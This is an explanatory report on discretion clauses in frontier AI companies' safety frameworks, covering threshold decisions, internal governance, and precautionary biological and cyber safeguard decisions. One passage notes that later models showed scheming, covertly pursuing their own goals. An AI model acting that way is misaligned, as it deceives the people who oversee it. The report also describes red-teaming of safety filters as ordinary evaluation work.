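# Discretion clauses in frontier AI safety frameworks and how companies have used them

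## What safety frameworks promise and where they leave room for judgment

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company sets out how it will manage the catastrophic risks of its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies adopted these policies voluntarily, although California and the European Union now attach legal duties to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

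Every framework contains discretion clauses, which are provisions that a company must use its own judgment to apply because they set no fixed test. Whether a company has kept its promises often depends on how it has used these clauses.

### The if-then structure

Pistillo (2025) explains in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that a framework has two parts. The company first describes a level of ability at which a model would be too dangerous to develop further or release without extra protection. It then commits to adding that protection once a model reaches the level, or to stopping if the protection falls short. This level is usually called a capability threshold, though Google DeepMind calls it a Critical Capability Level. Companies use ability as a proxy for risk because they can test what a model is able to help with, but nobody can directly measure how likely it is to contribute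 to a biological attack.

OpenAI, for example, rates a model's biological and chemical capability as High if the model can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, and "counterfactual" means compared with what that person could do using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI requires stronger security controls for a model that reaches this level, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company.

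OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies. If it finds that the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards, which might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, or limiting access to trusted users. The SAG assesses whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A model would reach Critical, the level above High, if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards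 for that level, and it promises to "halt further development" of any such model until it has.

### From one policy to twelve

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind dates its first version to 17 May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish similar frameworks, and four more joined later.

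Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three, and the others were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that had published nothing comparable, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

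METR looked for nine elements in twelve companies' safety frameworks. All twelve describe protections for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the files that hold what a model has learned and that a thief would need to run it. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when or how often they will run tests, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to testing that draws out a model's full abilities. Every company therefore reserved the power to rewrite its framework, and a third named no circumstances in which they would stop building a model. The survey records whether an element is present but not how strong it is, so these counts probably make the weaker policies look better than they are.

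The companies also differ in how much they rely on numbers. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Microsoft said it chose qualitative thresholds because they "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts".

### Six kinds of discretion clause

Discretion clauses fall into six kinds. OpenAI's framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, both contain all six.

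A threshold determination is the company's decision that a model has crossed a capability threshold, that it has not, or that neither can be shown. OpenAI considers its test scores but also relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds. If a company decides that a model falls short of a threshold, the safeguards for that threshold never become mandatory.

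Once a model crosses a capability threshold, someone has to judge whether the safeguards suffice. OpenAI asks that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it says its examples of safeguards are not a definitive checklist. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that, for instance, using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It deliberately leaves open what makes an argument strong, and it concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

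Some risk always remains, so companies must also judge whether to release a model or delay it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the "deployment go/no-go decisions" and can accept residual risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company will do next.

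Competitor clauses make a company's obligations depend on what other developers do. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself, subject to several conditions. Anthropic promises to delay its own work in certain competitive situations, but says it will often lack the information to know whether such a situation exists and will then have to "use our best judgment".

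Amendment clauses give companies more discretion than the others, because they let a company change every other clause in its framework. Both companies call their framework a "living document", and each can change it without the consent of anyone outside its own governance structure.

Disclosure clauses determine how much of this the public sees. OpenAI may publish its findings "redacted or summarized where necessary". Anthropic issues a periodic Risk Report on its models and may withhold parts of it for reasons that "include but are not limited to" legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists.

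### The case for discretion and the case against

Companies defend discretion mainly by arguing that existing tests cannot support a fixed rule. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of the RSP, wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. In these cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. This is precautionary activation, in which a company adopts the protections for a threshold because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it.

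Frameworks also leave room for judgment because companies cannot foresee every danger. Pistillo points out that GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest public model when the company wrote its first framework. Later models showed dangerous abilities that the framework did not cover, including scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. A company that could act only on its original thresholds would have no basis for responding to them.

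Precise rules can also become outdated or prove impossible to apply. The first RSP called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models Anthropic tested and the point of danger. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, because it could not confidently predict one with the techniques it had (Anthropic 2026). The company concluded that it needed more flexibility, and its revised policy asked for informal estimates instead. Critics can object that Anthropic missed one of its own numerical requirements, judged for itself that the risk was minimal, and removed the number.

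The main objection to discretion clauses is that they let companies judge themselves. The executives who decide whether a model is safe enough to release are also responsible for the company's revenue and its standing against rivals. Anthropic acknowledges that work on reducing risk "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

Outsiders have little to check the decision against. One criticism Pistillo collects is that reasonable observers could disagree about what a phrase such as "meaningfully improved assistance" covers. He contrasts this with a British government recommendation that observers with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model has met a threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks and concluded that vague commitments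 make it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its word. They also calculated that a company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54%, three times the median. Other companies already follow these better practices, so immature science cannot explain the whole shortfall.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because poor tests are a good reason for somebody to exercise judgment but do not show that the developer should be the one to do it. Anthropic partly concedes this, writing that the best arrangement would likely have third parties decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Discretion allows a company to release a doubtful model, but it also allows the company to add safeguards that no test result strictly required. A discretion clause is therefore not a weakness in itself, and judging one requires looking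 at how companies have used it.

### Telling loosening from tightening

A change or decision loosens a commitment if it permits something the company had prohibited, or requires less evidence or protection than before. It tightens the commitment if it does the reverse.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracks changes in wording by comparing twelve pairs of successive framework versions, commitment by commitment. A change counts only if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. The paper ranks "must" and "will" as the most binding terms, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore a loosening even if the rest of the sentence stays the same.

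Of 306 such changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. Zhu classed changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, but excluding them lowers the share only to 70%. Language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A larger limitation for judging whole frameworks is that the share excludes 173 newly added commitments and counts trivial and serious deletions equally.

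Counting edits to a framework also doesn't show how a company behaves. A company may weaken a written promise but still do everything it originally promised, or it may relax its practice without changing the text. Changes to the text should therefore be judged separately from decisions made under an unchanged text. A decision should be compared with the plain meaning of the text or, where the meaning is unclear, with the company's earlier decisions under the same wording. For example, a company may apply safeguards as a precaution when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a tightening if the framework requires safeguards only after a model has crossed the threshold, but mere compliance if the framework requires them unless the company can rule that out.

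A framework's substance and procedure should also be considered separately. The substance is which abilities call for safeguards, how strong the safeguards must be and how much evidence the company needs. Procedure covers who decides, when they decide and what the company publishes. A new requirement for board approval tightens procedure, but it cannot make up for a lower standard of protection, because the board would be approving models against that lower standard.

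Alder, an invented company, promises in its safety framework that if a model can give a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen, the company will release it only after outside testers have spent 200 hours trying and failing to break its filters.

| What Alder does | Text or decision | Substance or procedure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: a new model scores just under the warning line. The safety committee thinks the test is outdated and orders the 200 hours anyway. | Decision | Substance | Tightening |
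| June: Alder replaces "200 hours" with "extensive testing". | Text | Substance | Loosening |
| June: Alder adds a rule that the board must approve each release. | Text | Procedure | Tightening |
| September: a model clearly crosses the threshold. Testers spend 60 hours on its filters, the committee and the board call this extensive, and Alder releases the model. | Decision | Substance | Loosening |

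Counting two tightenings and two loosenings understates how much has changed. Alder has released a more dangerous model after less than a third of the testing it gave a safer one. The September release broke no rule because the June edit had removed the numerical requirement that would have prevented it.

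## Who makes the decisions inside each company

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) usually make it together. Google DeepMind leaves it to an "appropriate governance function" that it does not name. OpenAI's directors can reverse a decision, while Anthropic's directors and trustees usually learn of one after the executives have made it.

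### Anthropic

Anthropic makes its main judgments about risk in the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the company's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and the drafters may revise the report in response. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) receive the report and the comments and make the decision. They then send it, with the report and the internal comments, to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees separate from management. Directors and trustees can therefore see which criticisms the two executives rejected, but only after the decision.

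The board and the LTBT must approve a Risk Report themselves only when a marginal risk analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward". A marginal risk analysis is an argument that a model adds little to the danger other developers' models already pose. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role is major. The RSO's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so that judgment probably falls to the RSO, one of the two people whose approval is otherwise enough. If an argument relied partly on rivals' models and partly on Anthropic's own safeguards, the RSO could plausibly classify the role of the marginal risk analysis as major or not.

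Anthropic does not issue a Risk Report with each new model. When a release falls between two reports, the RSO approves it based on the company's risk assessments. If the model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must also publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not require the board or the LTBT to approve it. A model may therefore launch without going through the full procedure of drafting, comment, approval and notification, which applies to the periodic Risk Reports covering all the models.

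Anthropic committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in its first policy, published in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Today the RSO proposes changes to the policy with the chief executive, approves development and release decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, and receives reports of violations. One person therefore helps write the rules, interprets and applies them, and hears complaints about breaches. That probably makes decisions more consistent, but the policy doesn't assign anyone else to settle disputes about what it means.

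A company can also interpret its policy instead of amending it. At Anthropic, an amendment now needs the board's approval, while an interpretation needs only the RSO's. In the review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy, although on one reading it had to amend the policy first. The company considered the new tests stronger, and they may well have been. In the next version, in October 2024, it cleared up the ambiguity and moved away from tests fixed in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for board approval of each one to be practical.

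Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave the LTBT more influence. The trust can now request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the reviewers. The company must also brief the trustees regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses, which gives them a chance to hear about a model before the executives decide on it. An external review would give them technical advice that management did not write, which they may need because they come from many fields. The trust appointed the economist Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, in July 2026, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October.

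Version 3.2 tightened procedure but left the final decision with the chief executive and the RSO. External reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments normally arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report, and that it may require this later.

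The trustees also have leverage outside the policy. According to Anthropic (2026), they are independent of management and investors and hold no equity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, describes the trust as controlling Anthropic's board. He expects the company's planned stock market listing to put growing pressure on this structure. Trustees who objected to a release could press the directors to intervene, although this would be slower and less certain than a veto.

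### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee, whom the company calls "Leadership", appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which gives safety advice. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, and the group cannot "filibuster" a release by withholding its advice.

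The SAG makes the final decision on some earlier questions. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could cause severe harm, and in ambiguous cases it decides whether the framework covers a model. A coverage decision can matter more than a recommendation, because the framework requires no tests or safeguards for a model it does not cover. When the SAG reviews a model's safeguards, it can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger protections or narrower access. OpenAI asks it to keep such demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk of severe harm.

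OpenAI's board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can examine the process, review decisions and demand reports. The board has been able to reverse decisions since OpenAI's first framework, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). However, the framework does not require OpenAI to wait for the board before releasing a model. If the board reverses a decision after release, OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo misuse that has already happened.

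The committee has become more independent since OpenAI created it. Its four original leaders in May 2024 included Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI later turned it into an independent oversight committee without Altman, so he no longer helps to review his own decisions. Its chair became Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee still relies on company leadership to brief it on the safety tests for major releases, although it can ask for more.

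OpenAI's framework also contains a "fast-track" for cases where danger develops quickly, such as when the company discovers that a model is less safe than it thought. In these cases, the SAG handles the report urgently and its chair works with leadership on an immediate response, but the provision does not speed up a model's release.

OpenAI disclosed little of this process when it made three important decisions about a model called Astra in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout both posts and did not identify who had reached each conclusion,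 what the SAG had recommended or whether the board's committee had reviewed the matter. Readers could infer from the framework that the chief executive or a designee had approved the release, but not whether the approval followed the SAG's advice.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of release decisions.

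### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, gained a one-paragraph section on governance in April 2026. In it, Google DeepMind writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", but names no committee, council or job title.

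The unnamed governance function nevertheless has considerable power. Once a model reaches one of the framework's capability levels, the company can release it only after this function has found the remaining risk acceptable. If the level concerns AI research or misalignment, high-risk uses inside the company need the same approval. The function can also let the company skip the usual capability assessment before a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. Separately, the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to the framework.

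*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's staff, calls the new version a meaningful improvement but objects that Google DeepMind has not explained who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The post also points out that the framework now refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind", so the text does not even make clear whether the deciding body sits in the AI laboratory or its parent company. Google may well have a rigorous internal process, but outsiders cannot check whether the right body made a decision if they do not know which body that is.

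### The decision paths compared

| Decision | Who proposes or advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who is only informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ordinary Risk Report | Subject experts, with staff comments | Chief executive and RSO | Nobody named in the policy | Board and LTBT |
| Anthropic: Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk analysis | Subject experts, with staff comments | Chief executive, RSO, board and LTBT | Board or LTBT, by refusing approval | Other staff |
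| Anthropic: change to the policy | Chief executive and RSO, with the LTBT consulted | Board | Nobody named in the policy | Staff and public |
| OpenAI: release of a model | SAG | Chief executive or designee | Board | Employees who request a summary |
| OpenAI: change to the Preparedness Framework | SAG | Chief executive or designee | Board | Public |
| Google DeepMind: release of a model at a capability level | Not named | "Appropriate governance function" | Not named | Not named |

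Anthropic's board has more control over its company's safety policy than OpenAI's does. Anthropic's board must approve every change, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can approve a change on the SAG's advice and leave the board to reverse it. Required approval is the stronger check because the company cannot go ahead until the directors act, while a power of reversal has no effect unless they use it. Only OpenAI's framework expressly lets the board reverse the release of a model, but this difference may matter less than it seems, since directors can ordinarily instruct a chief executive whether or not a safety policy mentions it.

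### Reporting violations from inside

Anthropic lets employees report suspected breaches of its safety framework anonymously or under their own names. The recipients include the RSO and at least one executive whom the RSO does not manage. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not confirm. Anthropic promptly tells the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and "may" then tell the public.

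If a report concerns the RSO, at least one available recipient must be a board member. The RSP has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive, who shares the RSO's power to approve Risk Reports. In February 2026, Anthropic added more channels to its separate policy on reporting and retaliation, along with a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation without making an accusation.

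Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share its complete Risk Report with everyone who held regular clearance. It now has to share the complete report with at least 200 employees, and other cleared staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that, as the company grew, some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely. The change loosened procedure because fewer people can compare the full evidence with the decision and report any problems they find.

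OpenAI's framework has less detail on this subject. Any employee can raise a concern through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to investigate and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it confirms a violation. The framework does not require anyone to tell the board. Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, which gives them a way to find out whether leadership departed from the SAG's advice. Google DeepMind's framework mentions escalation procedures but describes no other channel for reporting violations.

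### Whether anyone has overruled management

Anthropic's published log of changes to its policy and OpenAI's two posts about Astra contain no case in which a board, committee or trust overruled management. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because neither company promises in its framework to announce such a reversal. OpenAI undertakes to publish its reasoning for major releases, so it might publish nothing if the board blocked a model outright. Directors and advisers can also change a decision before it becomes formal, by asking for more tests or signalling that they would object. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to issue every year, closes with a commentary from the LTBT, so Anthropic's trustees at least have a regular place to air disagreements.

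## Deciding whether a model has crossed a biological or cyber threshold

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model without knowing whether it could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. All three added safeguards anyway. In cybersecurity, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found throughout 2025 that their models fell short of the threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as having reached it in February 2026.

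### What the thresholds describe

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the company's CBRN-3 threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's High threshold concerns "meaningful" help for a similar novice. Under Google DeepMind's equivalent in August 2025, given in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), a model had to give someone with few resources significant help that substantially increased their ability to cause mass casualties.

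A model that helped a novice produce a weapon but not deploy it could cross Anthropic's threshold and still fall below Google DeepMind's. None of the three definitions specifies a numerical threshold for "significant", "meaningful" or "substantial" help.

A company also has to choose what to compare the model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's August 2025 wording used a world without generative AI. Both baselines leave out earlier chatbots, so neither company can keep a model below the threshold by showing that it is only slightly better than its predecessor.

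In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. Google DeepMind asks whether a model would help attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional severe harm.

### From test scores to expert opinion

Testing usually starts with questions that a computer can mark. Companies often give them to a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse, so that refusals do not hide its capabilities. OpenAI ran a series of these tests on ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and complete tasks for a user, before releasing it in July 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the following results for biology.

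| Test | Comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on fixing virology experiments | Average human: 40% | Above the human average, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | 19 PhD scientists: median 42%, consensus 54% | OpenAI's best result, but below both figures |
| Questions on practical knowledge rarely written down | PhD experts: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two figures |
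| Ten very hard questions that need a thorough literature search | OpenAI's earlier model o3: 1.5 correct on average | 4 correct |

Even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the human average on the virology questions. A test like this is saturated, meaning that so many models do well on it that a high score no longer separates a dangerous model from a safe one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the company's multiple-choice tests cover knowledge that an attacker would need but that would not be enough for an attack. A high score therefore doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous, though a low score is good evidence that it is safe.

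Scores also depend on how the company runs the test. A model with web access may find the answers online, which raises its score without showing that it can solve the problem. OpenAI had reported that o3 scored 43% on the protocol questions, just above the median scientist. After OpenAI removed more of these contaminated answers, o3's score fell below the median.

Trials that measure "uplift" match the wording of the thresholds more closely. Researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, and compare how well they do. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes such trials on acquiring biological weapons. Panoplia Laboratories ran a more realistic version, in which novices did physical laboratory work with or without help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. In November 2025, Google DeepMind used preliminary results from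 that trial to help assess Gemini 3 Pro, which was newer and more capable than any Gemini model in the trial. Laboratory trials probably give the best evidence about novices, but they are slow.

Companies also use red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Two virologists from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, spent about ten hours with ChatGPT agent. They found that it could handle several parts of a complex request in one conversation, where earlier models had needed more separate steps. SecureBio's wider team judged the agent about as capable as o3 on tasks that needed little research, but better on tasks that needed more. Some of the evidence was poor because, while SecureBio was running two of its question sets, the product apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through long searches. Its scores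 then dropped below o3's.

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use a helpful-only version of the model for three to five hours each. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, and they thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience. But they thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Because the threshold concerns novices, one could reasonably use this evidence to argue either that the model had crossed it or that it had not.

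At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence. Google DeepMind describes its biological determination as a "holistic, expert-led decision". As tests saturate, the decision depends more on these experts' opinions, and outsiders find it harder to tell whether another group would have agreed.

### Who has to prove what

Because the evidence is often inconclusive, the decision can depend on the burden of proof. Suppose a company's experts think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The company can release the model without safeguards if the framework requires them only for a model shown to have crossed the threshold, but it must add them if the framework requires them unless the company can rule out a crossing.

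The second rule is safer when a mistake could kill thousands of people and the drawbacks of the safeguards are much smaller. Still, the filters that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 sometimes block legitimate requests and require extra computing power.

Saturated tests make this choice matter more because they rarely prove that a model is either dangerous or safe. Under the first rule, a company could therefore keep releasing stronger models without new safeguards, while under the second, safeguards become normal for any advanced model. Even the second rule leaves room for discretion, because the company decides how much doubt it must remove before it has "ruled out" a crossing.

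In 2025, the three frameworks differed on how to treat a model that might have crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Google DeepMind wrote in November that it adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and that it labels a model accordingly and applies safeguards if it cannot rule out that the model has reached a level. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model that "reaches" High. Under that framework, staff should start preparing safeguards when a model seems likely to reach High, but there is no general rule for a model whose status remains uncertain.

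### Three precautionary decisions in biology

Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to release with its existing protections, but noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It then decided to give its next, more advanced model the stronger ASL-3 safeguards even if it had not established that they were necessary. Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready before they became mandatory and expected to need time to improve them.

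In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it activated ASL-3. Under the policy in force at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision.

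Anthropic added filters that check conversations in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous answers, and it paid outside researchers to find ways around them. The filters at first covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. To protect the model weights, Anthropic limited how much data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company reserved the right to turn off the new protections if it later found that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

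Outsiders could examine the types of test Anthropic used and try to break the filters on the released model, but they could not properly check the determination. Anthropic withheld the details of the attacks it was most worried about, to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them, so a reader cannot tell which test results mattered most.

OpenAI followed in July, rating ChatGPT agent High in biology and chemistry while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and the new one was slightly better. OpenAI argued that each improvement might look minor but that together they could take a model across the threshold. Considering the improvements together prevents a company from dismissing each one until it has released a model far above the threshold.

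Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI had rated High for biological risk. OpenAI used the same precautionary wording again for the main reasoning model in its *GPT-5* system card. *Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for its detailed system card. OpenAI gave outsiders more information than Anthropic had in its ASL-3 report. Readers could compare scores with human baselines and read SecureBio's findings, including the unfavourable ones, but they still had to trust OpenAI's account of how its decision-makers weighed this evidence.

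Google DeepMind reached a similar position on 1 August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model designed for long and difficult reasoning. For each type of risk, the company defines a dangerous level, called the Critical Capability Level, and an earlier "alert threshold". A model that reaches the alert threshold may be close to the Critical Capability Level and needs a closer look. Deep Think's knowledge of some weapons scenarios was enough to reach the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind said it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level.

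The company released Deep Think anyway, with extra filters, monitoring for misuse and restrictions on abusive accounts. It said an internal safety case, a structured argument that the model was safe enough, showed that these measures addressed the risks it had found. It also said its security already met the standard for the critical level. Google DeepMind's current framework does not name the body that makes release decisions, but the Deep Think model card named the company's Responsibility and Safety Council. Outsiders could see that the council had allowed the release before the company finished its assessment, but could not read the safety case.

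All three companies adopted stronger safeguards as a precaution, both to add protection and to avoid delaying release until they had finished working out how dangerous their models were. This is reasonable if the safeguards work, but if they fail, the company has released a model whose abilities it has not fully assessed.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI was for the first time calling a system safe because of its safeguards and not merely because it lacked dangerous abilities.

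### Models that companies placed below a threshold

The same post points out that ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier without a High rating. If the July evidence was strong enough to justify precaution, much of the same reasoning applied to o3, which OpenAI said was "on the cusp". SecureBio's findings partly support treating the two models differently, since the agent was better at tasks that required finding and combining many sources. But the difference was small, and OpenAI probably could have justified the precautionary rating earlier.

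Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards and, on the same day, released Claude Sonnet 4 under its older, weaker ASL-2 safeguards. It said Sonnet 4 had improved noticeably but "did not approach" the threshold, and pointed to a substantial gap between the two models in tests related to weapons. It also said Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level of safeguards. These negative findings matter as much as the decision to activate ASL-3, because a company that calls one model dangerous can use the comparison to reassure people about the others.

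Google DeepMind's later decision about Deep Think is harder to check. In August 2025 the company had applied precautionary safeguards because it was unsure whether the model had reached the critical level. In November it reported that further analysis had "confirmed" that the model had not. It did not explain what that analysis involved. The finding may still be right, but outsiders learned much less about the basis for it than about the company's original concern.

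By then the company had also changed the threshold. Under the new version, a model crossed it if its help to people with low to medium resources would cause additional harm "at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios. Google DeepMind (2025) described the new definitions as sharper and better at identifying the threats that needed the strictest controls. Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the new alert threshold for these weapons.

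Deep Think triggered an alert and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did not, even though Gemini 3 Pro seemed at least as knowledgeable. It did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of biology benchmarks and about as well on a test of virology troubleshooting. The change in definition probably explains much of the difference in outcome.

Google DeepMind had other evidence for its conclusion. Its experts found the model's answers generally accurate but not novel or detailed enough for an attacker with few resources to use. Outside testers found that the model could save time for people with technical training but was of little use to people without such training, and sometimes made them do worse. Those findings fit the wording of the threshold better than multiple-choice scores do. However, much of the testing was done on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind judged that the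 final version was not materially different and ran only limited further checks on it. It also kept its biological safeguards in place as a precaution.

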